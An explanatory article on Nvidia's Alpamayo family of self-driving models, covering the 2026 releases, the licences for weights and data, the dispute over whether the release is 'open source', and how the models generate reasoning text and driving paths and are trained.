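# Nvidia's open release of Alpamayo and its adoption by carmakers and researchers

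## Self-driving software, open models and Nvidia's January 2026 announcement

Alpamayo is a family of AI models for automated driving from Nvidia, the American company best known for its AI training chips. Each model uses video from a car's cameras to produce a path for the next few seconds and a short written explanation of the driving decision. Nvidia released Alpamayo 1 on 5 January 2026, free to download, with a simulator and a large collection of driving recordings, and has since added larger and smaller models. It also supplies carmakers and fleet operators with a separate product, a complete driving system called the Alpamayo Stack.

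### From separate modules to end-to-end learning

The car industry grades automation from 0 to 5 on a scale maintained by the engineering association SAE International. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but a human remains the driver and must supervise at all times. At Level 3 the car drives itself in certain conditions, and the human must take over on request. At Level 4 the car drives itself within set limits and nobody supervises. The Decoder's *Nvidia bets big on physical AI at GTC Taipei* gives the example of robotaxis that work without a driver inside a defined area. The step from Level 2 to Level 4 is large because a Level 2 system can make a mistake every day and still be useful, since the driver corrects it, while a Level 4 system has no driver to do so.

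For most of the field's history, engineers built driving software as a chain of separate programs. A perception program turns signals from cameras and other sensors into a list of objects with positions and speeds, and a planning program uses that list to choose a path. This design lets engineers test each program alone, and when a car brakes unnecessarily, they can usually find out which part failed.

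Problems arise where the perception program passes its output to the planner. Suppose a road worker stands in a junction and waves traffic through a red light. If the perception program passes on only "pedestrian, standing" and "traffic light, red", the planner gets no information about the wave, because the list has no field for it. Engineers can add one, but they will then need another for the next unusual case, and so on. Nvidia (2026) made the same point more generally in its January announcement, saying that separating perception from planning can limit how well a system scales when new or unusual situations arise.

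End-to-end learning replaces the separate modules with a single neural network that takes in video and outputs a path. Developers train it on recorded human driving until its paths resemble those people took. The system doesn't reduce the video to a hand-written list first, so information such as a person's wave at least reaches the part that chooses the path. *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), by KE:SAI, a research group that trains such networks, discusses two faults of imitation. One is the copycat problem, in which a network learns to continue the car's recent motion instead of responding to the road. The other is target point bias, in which it steers too strongly towards the next point on the navigation route.

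A network also learns uneventful driving best, because that makes up most of its recordings. The remaining situations, which developers call the long tail, are each rare but together cause much of the difficulty. A developer may have few or no recordings of a worker overruling a traffic light, yet a large fleet will meet such scenes regularly. Collecting more data helps, but slowly, since most new recordings will show the same motorways as the old ones.

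### Why a driving model would produce words

Alpamayo models are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take in camera video and text and produce both text and a driving action. Nvidia builds them on a more general vision-language model, then trains them for driving. The broader training may help in rare cases, because a scene can be new as a whole while its parts are familiar. Even if the driving recordings contain no junction where a road worker directs traffic, the training on images and text probably covered road workers, hand signals and the convention that a person directing traffic overrides the lights. Writing out its reasoning before choosing a path is a way for the model to combine those parts. Nvidia calls this text Chain-of-Causation because it links the decision to its causes in the scene.

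Having a driving model explain its decisions also has legal and commercial appeal. The Next Web's *Nvidia opens up Alpamayo 2, a driving model that reasons out loud* calls the approach as much a regulatory strategy as a technical one, on the grounds that a car that gives a reason for swerving is easier to certify, audit and defend. Engineers would also like to know, after a failure, whether the model misread the scene or read it correctly but drove badly.

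All of this depends on the model's written reasoning being connected to how it drives. A model can produce a plausible explanation and a path that does not follow from it. Nvidia's researchers trained specifically against this mismatch, and Nvidia's *LLM Info* (2026), a fact page on Alpamayo last updated in August, reports that the training raised the consistency between reasoning and action by 37%.

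According to the fact page, the technical paper on the first model reports up to 12% better planning accuracy on difficult cases than a comparison model that produced only a path, and 35% fewer close encounters in simulation. These are Nvidia's own figures, and they are decent evidence that reasoning improves driving when the rest of the model stays much the same. They don't show that a reasoning model beats a good model of another kind. KE:SAI's end-to-end network outperformed both Alpamayo 1 and its successor, 1.5, in Nvidia's own simulator. It has 68 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, compared with 10 billion for Alpamayo 1, and it trained in under a day on a single machine with eight GPUs. The comparison isn't conclusive because it leaves out the newer and larger Alpamayo 2 Super, but it suggests that written reasoning is not decisive by itself.

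### Open weights, fine-tuning, teachers and students

A model's weights are its trained parameters. A model has open weights when its developer publishes them for download, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify the model, though the weights alone are not enough to rebuild it. KE:SAI point out that Nvidia published the weights of Alpamayo 1 and the code for running it, but not the 80,000 hours of driving data behind it or the training recipe. They reserve the term "fully open" for releases that include data, code, models and evaluations. Nvidia called the models "open-source" in the headline of its January announcement, but its August fact page lists "Alpamayo is open source" among common wrong claims and uses "open weights" instead.

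Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a developer's own data. A carmaker might fine-tune Alpamayo on recordings from its own test cars, captured from its own camera positions and showing the road signs of the countries where it sells. This takes far less data and computing than training a model from scratch, which is much of the reason to use somebody else's weights.

Distillation is the other main technique. A developer runs a large model, the teacher, over many driving clips in a data centre and trains a much smaller model, the student, to reproduce the results. The student can learn from the teacher's outputs (its paths and explanations) or from its internal features (the intermediate numbers it computes). Hugging Face's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* lists both as ways to use Alpamayo 2 Super. The student will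 usually be less capable than its teacher, but it has to fit on the car's computer and respond within a fraction of a second. In a test with seven cameras, Alpamayo 2 Super needed about 70 gibibytes of memory on a data-centre GPU, while Nvidia's in-vehicle computer has 64 gigabytes for everything it runs.

### Nvidia's vehicle products and the two Alpamayos

That in-vehicle computer is DRIVE AGX Thor, on which Nvidia intends the small models to run. Hyperion is Nvidia's reference design for an automated vehicle's computers and sensors. Carmakers can pair it with Nvidia's driving software or their own, as Potter explains in *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push*. Nvidia (2026) describes Halos as a safety system of hardware, software, tools and models that covers the work from the data centre to the car.

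The Alpamayo Stack is Nvidia's product meant to drive a car, which neither Hyperion nor a downloaded Alpamayo model does by itself. Lambert (2026) reports in *Lucid's 25,000 Bolt robotaxis will run on Nvidia's self-driving software* that the stack runs on Hyperion and combines what Nvidia calls "reasoning AI" with conventional perception and planning. Nvidia's complete system therefore keeps the older modular design alongside the newer approach.

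The open models and the Stack also reach users differently. Any developer who accepts the terms can download an Alpamayo model without contacting Nvidia. A carmaker or fleet operator adopts the Stack by agreement, as the European ride-hailing company Bolt did in October 2026, and then works with Nvidia to adapt it. So a carmaker's choice of the Stack is not evidence that its engineers use the open models, and a laboratory's download of a model does not directly increase sales of the Stack. News reports often call either one "Alpamayo", and Nvidia's own usage has been inconsistent. In August its fact page listed "Alpamayo is NVIDIA's self-driving stack" as an error, but by October the company was announcing customers for a self-driving stack called Alpamayo.

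### The announcement of 5 January 2026

Nvidia presented the family at CES, the annual technology show in Las Vegas. The release had three parts.

The model, Alpamayo 1, had 10 billion parameters, and Nvidia called it the industry's first reasoning vision-language-action (VLA) model for the research community. It came with open weights and scripts for running it, under terms that at first excluded commercial use.

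AlpaSim, the simulator, was fully open source. It imitates a car's sensors and the surrounding traffic, and lets developers test a model in closed loop, where the model's driving affects the situations it faces next. Open-loop testing, which is cheaper, compares a model's path with the one a human took in a recording. A small steering error has little effect in an open-loop test because the next frame still shows the road from the human driver's position, so the error cannot grow.

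The rest of the release was the Physical AI Open Datasets, which contain more than 1,700 hours of driving from many countries, including rare and complex scenes. That is a lot of video for a university group, but it is only about a fiftieth of the amount Nvidia used to train Alpamayo 1, and it is separate from that training data.

Nvidia said Alpamayo models would serve as large teacher models "rather than running directly in-vehicle". Developers would fine-tune them and distill them into their own driving software. They could also use Alpamayo 1 to label recordings automatically or to evaluate other models. Nvidia promised that later models in the family would be larger, reason in more detail, accept more kinds of input and come with options for commercial use.

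In the keynote at the same show, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that the first passenger car "featuring Alpamayo", the new Mercedes-Benz CLA, would soon be on the road, according to Nvidia's account of the event (Nvidia, 2026). The Information used the more careful phrase "tech based on Alpamayo" and added that a human driver would have to be ready to take over at any moment, which makes the car Level 2 in practice. Huang most likely meant Nvidia's full driving software, with some component derived from the Alpamayo work, and not the model that researchers could download that day. He expected the CLA on European and American roads in the first half of 2026, but the August fact page lists the first production vehicles with distilled Alpamayo models for around late 2026 or early 2027. Both dates can be right only if "Alpamayo" had a broader meaning in the keynote than on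 the fact page.

Nvidia also named organisations that supported the release. It said that the British carmaker JLR, the American electric-car maker Lucid, the ride-hailing company Uber and Berkeley DeepDrive, a research centre at the University of California, were "showing interest" in Alpamayo as a way to develop software for Level 4. Nvidia made a stronger claim in the summary at the top of the same announcement, where it said such companies could now "fast-track" their plans for Level 4.

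In their statements, representatives of Lucid, JLR and Uber did not say that their companies were using Alpamayo or had decided to. Lucid's Kai Stepper praised simulation, datasets and reasoning models in general, without naming Alpamayo. JLR's Thomas Müller welcomed the decision to open-source models, and Uber's Sarfraz Maredia spoke of new opportunities for the industry. Wei Zhan, codirector of Berkeley DeepDrive, came closest to describing a plan, expecting that access to Alpamayo would let the centre train at a larger scale than before. Nvidia warned on its August fact page that showing interest "is not the same as confirmed production deployment".

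### Releases to December 2026

- Autumn 2025: Nvidia's researchers published the technical paper on the first model, then called Alpamayo-R1.
- 5 January 2026: Nvidia released the model under the name Alpamayo 1, with AlpaSim and the datasets. It has since renamed it again, to Alpamayo 1 Nano.
- March 2026: Nvidia unveiled Alpamayo 1.5, also with 10 billion parameters. The Decoder singled out the new ability to steer the model's driving with commands in ordinary language.
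- 31 May 2026: Nvidia announced Alpamayo 2 Super at its conference in Taipei, where the date on Nvidia's press release (2026) was already 1 June. The release gave the size as 32 billion parameters; Nvidia now counts 34 billion, including the part that generates the path.
- 4 August 2026: Nvidia made Alpamayo 2 Super available for commercial use. The same permissive licence now covers the earlier models as well.
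- 21 October 2026: Nvidia announced Alpamayo 2 Edge in Berlin. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *英伟达GTC柏林扩大欧洲自动驾驶合作* (2026), reported a model of 2 billion parameters, optimised for DRIVE AGX Thor and designed to run ten times a second. With it Nvidia departed from the January plan of publishing only teachers.
- 10 November 2026: Nvidia published a technical account of the small model, *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026). To save computing time, Alpamayo 2 Edge generates written reasoning only when a situation calls for it.
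- 1 December 2026: Nvidia extended Alpamayo 2 Edge beyond passenger cars, to vehicles for farming, construction, mining and logistics and to mobile robots.

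## What Nvidia released and what its licences allow

Nvidia published the parts of Alpamayo under several licences, and permission to use one part does not cover the others. A company may sell products built with the models and the code. It may use Nvidia's public driving recordings only for its own development work, and only for a year. Nvidia has not released the far larger collection of recordings it used to train the models. The table is based on the terms listed on Nvidia's fact page in August 2026.

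| Part of the release | Terms | What a developer may do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of Alpamayo 1, 1.5 and 2 Super | OpenMDW-1.1 | Use, modify, sell and pass on |
| Source code, including the simulator and training tools | Apache-2.0 | Use, modify, sell and pass on |
| Software kit for reading the recordings | MIT | Use, modify, sell and pass on |
| Physical AI driving recordings | Nvidia's dataset agreement | Use internally for 12 months; no passing on |
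| Reconstructed 3D scenes | Nvidia's dataset agreement or a separate one for the scenes (the fact page lists both) | Probably much the same as for the recordings |
| Cosmos Drive Dreams, a set of synthetic driving scenes | CC-BY-4.0 | Use, modify, sell and pass on, with credit |
| Recordings used to train the models | None | Nothing |

### Weights and code

Nvidia distributes the weights through Hugging Face, a site where developers publish AI models. Downloads are free, but users must first log in and accept the terms. The first model, Alpamayo 1, is small enough for most laboratories to use. It is a 22-gigabyte download and runs on a single graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

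The code is on GitHub under Apache-2.0, a standard open-source licence. The licence covers the scripts that run the models, the AlpaSim simulator, and the tools for training and labelling. Anyone may change this code and sell the result, provided they keep the notices and state what they changed.

Nvidia states on the front page of its code repository, *Alpamayo 1*, that the weights it released in January had not gone through the last training stage described in its research paper. In that stage, which uses reinforcement learning, the model receives scores for its reasoning and driving, and training adjusts it to raise them. The 37% gain in consistency between reasoning and action came from this stage, so the released weights lacked it. Nvidia published code for the stage in April 2026, and it trained both Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2 Super with reinforcement learning before releasing them.

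Nvidia also offers Alpamayo 1.5 in a container, which bundles the model with the software needed to run it. According to Nvidia's *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026), the company's software licence governs the container, and OpenMDW-1.1 governs the model inside. A developer who wants only the permissive terms of OpenMDW-1.1 can download the weights directly.

### The first licence and the change of August 2026

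Nvidia published the weights of Alpamayo 1 on Hugging Face on 3 December 2025, a month before the announcement in Las Vegas. It released them under a non-commercial licence and offered commercial licences on request (Nvidia, *Alpamayo 1*). According to the code repository, developers could use the model for research, experimentation and evaluation, but not in production or commercial applications. The link to the licence led to an error page until a user corrected the address (duckyblue, in *Update README.md*) and Nvidia's Boris Ivanovic accepted the change.

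A non-commercial licence that Nvidia attached to a model other than Alpamayo defines non-commercial use as research or evaluation only and applies the same limit to derivative works. It also lets Nvidia and its affiliates use those derivative works commercially. If Alpamayo 1's licence had the same terms, a carmaker that fine-tuned the model could not have sold its version, but Nvidia could have.

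These terms fitted poorly with the January announcement, in which Nvidia recommended that companies use the model as a teacher to train their own driving software. A company could try that in its laboratory but would have needed a separate agreement before selling cars with software trained this way.

In January, Nvidia promised commercial options only for later models. The licence it adopted in August, OpenMDW-1.1, also covers the older ones, and Nvidia confirmed that developers could deploy any of them commercially without further permission. Nvidia's *Alpamayo 1.5 10B* (2026), the catalogue entry for the March model, now describes it as ready for commercial use. Some older pages kept the non-commercial wording. Nvidia says on its fact page that the repositories' licence tags and the August announcement override that wording, but a cautious company would save a copy of both.

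### What OpenMDW-1.1 permits and requires

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects, released the first version of OpenMDW with the PyTorch Foundation in 2025. Version 1.1 followed on 28 May 2026, when the Linux Foundation announced that Nvidia would adopt the licence for future releases of its Cosmos, Isaac GR00T, Ising and Nemotron model families. Alpamayo joined them in August. By the end of that month, a writer on the licence's own website had counted 48 groups of models from 12 groups of publishers under one version or the other (cross, 2026, *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape*).

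The licence is about a page long. It covers "Model Materials", meaning one or more models, including their architecture and parameters, and any data, documentation and software the publisher provides with them under the agreement. Its central sentence lets the recipient "deal in the Model Materials without restriction" under copyright, patent, database and trade secret rights, which includes fine-tuning a model, building others from it and selling copies. The licence doesn't require companies to publish their changes, so a company can charge for a fine-tuned version and keep the new weights secret.

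A company that passes on any of the material must include a copy of the agreement and keep any applicable copyright and origin notices. Dolan (2026), writing for the Linux Foundation in *For Approval*, points out that these conditions are lighter than those of Apache-2.0 because a developer need not list the changes. The licence sets no end date and, like the MIT licence, lacks the word "irrevocable", which Apache-2.0 contains.

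The licence places no conditions on a model's outputs. This matters for distillation because some AI companies restrict what customers may do with their models' outputs. In its technical guide to Alpamayo 2 Super, Nvidia confirms that developers can deploy distilled models commercially without asking its permission.

A person or company loses all these rights if it files, maintains or voluntarily joins a lawsuit claiming that the Model Materials infringe a patent or copyright, whoever the defendant is. A supplier with patents on path planning, for example, would lose its rights to an Alpamayo model by suing Nvidia over that model or by suing a rival for using it. A company that is sued first keeps its rights if it responds with a corresponding claim, and a patent dispute about an unrelated product has no effect. In version 1.0, only patent suits ended the licence. Dolan describes the addition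 of copyright suits as the only substantive change in version 1.1, which the foundation based on comments from corporate legal teams.

Nvidia provides the models without any warranty, even that they don't infringe anyone's rights. The licence also makes users "solely responsible" for clearing other people's rights in the materials, a clause that the lawyer Pamela Chestek thinks is a serious mistake. In *For Approval*, Chestek (2026) says that a court could treat the clause as a duty, and that a user who failed to perform it could then lose the licence. The duty would be impossible to perform if the publisher had not disclosed the training data. Chestek imagines a publisher that is sued over something a customer did and ends the customer's licence to limit its own liability.

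The objection applies to Alpamayo because outsiders cannot inspect the recordings used to train it. The licence's wording also gives the objection some support, since it grants permissions "subject to your compliance with this agreement". But the clause appears among the disclaimers, and a court might well read it as another statement that the publisher accepts no liability. The risk is worth noting for a company's lawyers, but it is probably small compared with the ordinary risk that a third party sues over the training data.

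### Alpamayo 2 Edge and AlpaJudge

The licences are less certain for two models that Nvidia introduced after August, Alpamayo 2 Edge and AlpaJudge, which scores the quality of written reasoning. Alpamayo 2 Edge most likely also carries OpenMDW-1.1, because Nvidia listed it among its open models in December and had already applied the licence to the rest of the family. Nvidia also built it on Cosmos 3 Edge, which belongs to one of the model families for which the company announced OpenMDW in May.

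The inference is weaker for AlpaJudge because it is an evaluation tool, not a driving model. The word "open" in a press release doesn't establish that either licence allows commercial use, because Nvidia also called Alpamayo 1 open while its licence excluded commercial use. A developer should check the licence attached to each download before building a product on it.

### The public recordings and their terms

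The main public dataset consists of 306,152 clips of 20 seconds each, or about 1,700 hours. Nvidia recorded them in 25 countries and more than 2,500 cities. Every clip has video from seven cameras around the car. Nearly all have data from lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and a little over half have radar. The dataset is 133 terabytes and would take about 15 days to download at a steady 100 megabytes a second.

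Nvidia supplies 2,077 written reasoning labels for 1,740 clips, which is only about one clip in 176. People have checked the 1,728 labels meant for training. The company holds back a further set of clips for a public competition.

The reconstructed scenes come from Omniverse NuRec, Nvidia's software for turning recorded drives into 3D scenes that a simulator can show from new positions. There are more than 1,500 scenes of about 20 seconds each, or a little over eight hours of driving in total. The set is easily large enough for testing a model but small for training one.

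The terms of the dataset agreement given here come from Nvidia's summary on its fact page. A user may download, modify and reproduce the recordings for "internal development" of automated driving and driver assistance "using NVIDIA technology", but may not redistribute them or make derivative works. The permission expires 12 months after the first download, and Nvidia can revoke it sooner. The agreement prohibits using the recordings for surveillance, law enforcement, re-identifying people or inferring biometric traits.

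Several of these phrases are hard to apply. Nvidia allows users to modify the dataset but not to create derivative works, and the difference between the two is unclear. "Using NVIDIA technology" might mean only that a developer must train on Nvidia's chips, or it might mean that the finished system must run on them. "Internal development" suits a university less well than an engineering department, because researchers normally publish their results and often their models too.

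The deadline also causes trouble if other researchers want to repeat an experiment two years after its publication, because the original group's permission will have run out by then. Newcomers could accept the terms and download the recordings themselves, as long as Nvidia still offers them. A user probably could not extend the permission by downloading everything again, since the 12 months run from the *initial* download.

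### The private training data

Nvidia trained Alpamayo 2 Super on about 115,000 hours of driving video, up from about 80,000. The public recordings equal roughly 1.5% of the larger total.

For written reasoning the difference is much greater. Nvidia trained Alpamayo 2 Super on about 3.7 million reasoning labels, according to the model's documentation (Nvidia's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026)). That is nearly 1,800 times as many as it has published. The counts exaggerate the difference in value, because machines wrote many of the private labels and people verified most of the public ones. Nvidia has also released a tool that developers can use to produce more labels from their own recordings. Still, a group that started with only the public material could not come close to repeating the original training.

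Nvidia's basic descriptions of its private data are inconsistent. The model page for Alpamayo 1 lists 700,000 reasoning labels, while Nvidia's fact page lists 3 million for Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 together. The larger number may apply to the later model, but nobody outside the company can check.

### Whether "open source" is the right name

"Open source" has a fairly settled meaning for software. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit, maintains the standard definition and reviews licences against it. Nvidia's January headline was about open-source models, but the text below it used the more exact terms "open model weights" and "open-source inferencing scripts". The headline was wrong about Alpamayo 1, because open-source licences must allow commercial use and Alpamayo 1's did not.

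The August licence removed that obstacle. Nvidia notes on its fact page that the Initiative has not approved OpenMDW-1.1, but this had little significance at the time, because the Linux Foundation asked for approval only on 13 August. In the request, Dolan affirms that the licence meets the standard definition, including its ban on discrimination against fields of use. Three days later, Chestek replied that the licence was not an acceptable open-source licence as long as the clause on clearing rights could terminate it.

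Approval of the licence would not make Alpamayo an open-source AI system, however. OpenMDW does not require a publisher to release every component. It covers only what the publisher distributes, as the Linux Foundation's *The Open Source Legacy and AI's Licensing Challenge* explains, so a publisher can apply it to weights alone.

The Initiative has a separate standard for whole systems, the Open Source AI Definition, which LexBlog mentions among efforts to address the fact that AI involves more than software. Version 1.0, from 2024, requires that people be free to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose. The developer must therefore provide the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

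Alpamayo does well on parameters if the Initiative accepts the licence, but its code is only partly available. Nvidia has published its tools for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but these start from an already trained model, and KE:SAI's researchers found that the original training recipe for Alpamayo 1 was missing.

Alpamayo clearly fails the definition on data. The definition allows a developer to withhold data it cannot share, but asks for a thorough account of where the data came from and how the developer selected and processed it. Nvidia acknowledges that it has described the 115,000 hours of recordings only by type and volume, and that it has published no technical report on Alpamayo 1.5 or 2 Super.

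The release can still reasonably be called open. The Next Web judged it "genuinely open, at least by the industry's standards", citing the weights, the code for running the model and the labelling tool. Those standards are loose. TechTarget's *A legal minefield* observes that many people use "open weight" for any model that the public can obtain or run on its own machines, whatever the licence permits. Nvidia's terms are generous by comparison, particularly on outputs. A supplier also gains much more from the right to modify and sell a driving model than from a right to repeat the training, which few companies could afford.

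That argument works for product developers but is weaker for anyone who has to judge the model's safety. A researcher may want to know how much snow the training data includes, or whether a test scene also appeared in it, and permission to sell the weights doesn't help answer either question. "Open weights with open-source tools" describes the release accurately and is close to the wording Nvidia now recommends.

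### A supplier that wants to sell a fine-tuned model

Suppose a parts supplier wants to sell driver-assistance software to carmakers. It downloads Alpamayo 2 Super and the public recordings, fine-tunes the model on those recordings and its own, distills the result into a small student model, and sells the student model.

The model licence permits all of these steps. The supplier does not have to pay Nvidia, ask for permission or reveal its new weights. If it gives a carmaker the fine-tuned teacher, it must include the licence and the notices. It might not have to include them with a student that contains none of Nvidia's parameters and has learned only from the teacher's outputs, though doing so would do no harm. The supplier may also use the training scripts to make a commercial product, under Apache-2.0.

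The supplier can clearly use the recordings inside the company during the first 12 months, at least if it trains on Nvidia's chips, but it clearly cannot give them to a carmaker that wants to repeat its tests. Its right to sell a model trained on them is doubtful. Lawyers have not settled whether AI models in general count as derivative works of their training data. If they do, the agreement forbids the supplier even to make such a model. If they don't, the supplier still has to argue that a product on sale to carmakers falls within "internal development".

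Nvidia's assurance that developers can deploy distilled models without further permission doesn't resolve this, because it concerns the model licence. The supplier might run the teacher over Nvidia's clips and train the student on the results. OpenMDW-1.1 places no conditions on the paths and explanations the teacher produces, but the student also needs the accompanying video, which remains under the dataset agreement.

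The supplier's position gets worse over time, because carmakers sell a car model for years and have to support it for longer. If a fault appears in the third year, the engineers may need to retrain the software or find out what it learned from a particular clip, but they will no longer have permission to use Nvidia's recordings. The summary of the terms also does not cover what happens to an AI model trained while the permission was valid. The phrase "using NVIDIA technology" would be a further concern for a supplier whose carmaker chose another company's in-vehicle computer.

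It is safer for the supplier to train the product only on its own recordings and keep Nvidia's for prototypes and internal tests, or to get written permission from Nvidia before starting. Engineers cannot easily remove the influence of certain clips from a trained model. To undo training on Nvidia's recordings, the supplier would have to return to the original weights, fine-tune again without those recordings, distill a new student and repeat its safety tests.

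## How the Alpamayo models produce reasons and a driving path

Each Alpamayo teacher model combines two neural networks. The larger, the backbone, is a vision-language model that takes in the camera images and generates the Chain-of-Causation. The smaller, the action expert, generates the path. Nvidia's researchers introduced this design for the first model, described in *Alpamayo-R1* (Cao, Che, Chen and colleagues, 2025), and the company kept it for Alpamayo 1.5 and 2 Super. In Alpamayo 1, the backbone has 8.2 billion parameters and the action expert 2.3 billion.

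### From camera images to a written reason

Alpamayo 1 receives images from four cameras: a wide-angle and a telephoto camera at the front of the car, and one pointing to each side. According to Nvidia's fact page, it uses four frames from each camera, taken a tenth of a second apart. It also receives the car's recent motion and a text prompt.

The backbone works on tokens, which are small pieces of text or image in numerical form. An encoder turns an image into tokens by dividing it into squares of 14 by 14 pixels, describing each square with a list of numbers, and then halving the resulting grid in both directions. An image of 448 by 280 pixels becomes a grid of 32 by 20 squares and then one of 16 by 10, or 160 tokens. Sixteen such images come to 2,560 tokens. Because each extra camera adds tokens and therefore computing time, the researchers also tested encoders that compress images from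 several cameras together. One of these used a twentieth as many tokens with no loss of path accuracy.

The backbone then generates its explanation one token at a time. Each token depends on the images, the motion, the prompt and the text so far. In a scene much like this one, a version of the model generated the explanation that the car was "nudging to the right to avoid construction barriers".

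The action expert uses information about the images, the motion and the prompt as well as the explanation. Each layer of the backbone stores intermediate results as it processes each token, and each layer of the action expert uses the results from the matching backbone layer (Kim, Son and colleagues, *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs*, 2026). The expert can therefore respond to the barriers even if the explanation leaves them out. But the path can also contradict the explanation, because nothing in the design forces the expert to follow the text.

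The text and the driving path also depend on partly different sections of the backbone. When Kim and colleagues ranked the components of Alpamayo 1.5 by their importance to each output, the two rankings largely agreed in roughly the first two dozen layers and diverged in the later ones.

### From random noise to a path

The action expert produces 64 pairs of numbers, an acceleration and a curvature for each tenth of a second over the next 6.4 seconds. It uses flow matching, which turns random numbers into a plausible answer in small steps.

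For each training example, let $a$ be the list of accelerations and curvatures from a human's recorded driving, and let $\varepsilon$ be an equally long list of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution. Training picks a value of $t$ between 0 and 1 and mixes the two lists:

$$z_t = (1-t)\,\varepsilon + t\,a$$

At $t=0$ the mixture is pure noise, and at $t=1$ it is the human's driving. In between it moves along a straight line at a constant velocity, $a-\varepsilon$. The action expert receives the mixture, the value of $t$ and the backbone's stored results, $h$. Its output is an estimate, $v$, of that velocity, and training reduces the squared error:

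$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert v(z_t, t; h) - (a-\varepsilon)\rVert^2$$

In a one-number example that ignores the real system's rescaling, suppose the human braked at −2 metres per second squared and the random draw was 1. The mixture at the halfway point is then −0.5, and the target velocity is −3. Moving from −0.5 at that velocity for the remaining half unit of time gives −2, the human's value.

On the road there is no recording to aim for. The action expert starts from fresh noise and takes ten steps, recomputing the velocity each time:

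$$z_{t+0.1} = z_t + 0.1\,v(z_t, t; h)$$

It needs several steps because many scenes have more than one good path. Suppose half the drivers in the training data passed an obstacle on the left and half on the right. At pure noise, the estimate with the smallest error points to the average of the two paths, so a single full step would send the car straight at the obstacle. After one small step, the mixture is usually a little closer to one of the two paths. The next estimate shifts toward that side, and the later steps complete a path that resembles one a driver took. Different starting noise can produce a path on the other side, so developers can sample several paths for one scene.

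Cao and colleagues compared flow matching with a model of the same size that generated its path as tokens, the way a language model generates words. With flow matching, 97% of the paths kept acceleration within a comfortable range, against 44% for the other model. In simulation, the car also drove about twice as far between incidents that were its fault. The two models also represented paths differently, so the comparison doesn't show how much of these gains came from flow matching. The gain in speed is easier to attribute, since generating the path as 127 separate tokens took 222 milliseconds, while five flow-matching steps took less than 9.

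### Why the model predicts acceleration and curvature

The researchers first tried a simpler design, in which the model predicts the 64 positions directly, but found that noise in the sensor data disrupted training. Recorded positions are slightly wrong, and an error of 5 centimetres over a tenth of a second looks like a change in speed of half a metre per second. A model trained on these positions learns the jitter, which the car's steering and braking controllers then have to smooth out. Nvidia instead fits a smoothed series of accelerations and curvatures to each recording and trains the model on those.

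To get positions back, the software treats the car as a unicycle, which can roll and turn but cannot slide sideways. If $s_i$ is the speed at step $i$, $\theta_i$ the heading, $u_i$ the acceleration and $\kappa_i$ the curvature, and each step lasts $\Delta = 0.1$ seconds, then:

$$s_{i+1} = s_i + \Delta\,u_i$$

$$\theta_{i+1} = \theta_i + \Delta\,\kappa_i s_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^2 \kappa_i u_i$$

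The next position follows from the average of the old and new velocities. Curvature is one divided by the turning radius, so a curvature of 0.05 describes a circle with a radius of 20 metres. One step later, a car travelling on this circle at 10 metres per second and braking at 2 metres per second squared will have slowed to 9.8 metres per second, turned just under three degrees and travelled about a metre.

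Each position depends on the one before, so the path cannot jump sideways. Nvidia calls such paths dynamically feasible, which is true of their shape, but the equations don't limit how hard the car brakes or how sharply it turns. The model has to learn those limits from the recordings.

### Labels that link a decision to its cause

The first model's backbone came from Cosmos-Reason, a vision-language model that Nvidia had trained on 3.7 million questions and answers about the physical world. The researchers first taught it to drive using their 80,000 hours of recordings. They added tokens for acceleration and curvature to its vocabulary so that it could learn explanations and driving as one sequence. On the road, the action expert supplies the path, so the car doesn't use these tokens.

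Nvidia then trained the model to reason. The first of three stages was building a dataset of explanations. The researchers found three faults in existing datasets. Some explanations were vague, such as advice to be cautious, and others listed facts irrelevant to the decision, such as sunny weather. Annotators had also watched the whole clip, so they sometimes explained a decision by something that happened after it, which teaches a model to name causes it cannot yet see.

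Cao and colleagues therefore fixed a list of 15 driving decisions, seven about speed and eight about steering and lanes, and allowed at most one of each kind per label. For most events, the labeled moment is half a second before the car begins to react. Annotators first see only the two seconds up to that moment and mark whatever might influence the driver. They then watch the next six seconds, choose the decision the driver made, and write an explanation that uses only the causes they already marked, plus the route or traffic rules where relevant.

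People did this for about a tenth of the data. GPT-5, a general model from OpenAI, labelled the rest by a similar procedure. The finished set had 700,000 video segments. In a check on 2,000 samples, the structured labels scored 133% higher on cause and effect than free-form explanations. GPT-5 also did the grading. Relying on it alone would have been a serious weakness, but the researchers compared its verdicts with human ones and found that they agreed 92% of the time.

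Nobody asked the drivers why they braked, so even the best label is an outsider's inference about the likely cause. The model learns to produce reasons that fit the visible scene and the car's motion, and these will usually, but not always, be the driver's real reasons.

### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The second stage was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce the explanation and the driving in each example. This taught the model the form of a good explanation, but it still sometimes named causes that weren't in the scene, and its path sometimes contradicted its text. In one case, the model correctly wrote that the car should stop and then move off, but the path it produced stopped halfway and never resumed.

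The third stage, reinforcement learning, corrects the model's own attempts. The model produces several explanations and paths for the same scene, and each attempt $i$ earns a reward $r_i$. Its advantage is the difference from the group's average:

$$A_i = r_i - \bar{r}$$

Training raises the probability of the attempts with the largest advantages the most, and a penalty stops the model from drifting too far from its fine-tuned version. The reward has three parts:

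- **Reasoning:** A large reasoning model compares the explanation with the reference label and gives it 0 to 5 points.
- **Consistency:** Simple rules work out which manoeuvre the explanation describes and which one the path performs. The attempt earns 1 if they agree in both speed and steering, and 0 otherwise.
- **Path quality:** The attempt loses points for distance from the human's path, for collisions and for jerky motion.

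The researchers added these parts one at a time to a small model with 0.5 billion parameters. "Path error" is the average distance in metres between the model's most likely path and the human's.

| Training | Path error | Reasoning score (0–5) | Consistency (0–1) | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| With reasoning reward | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
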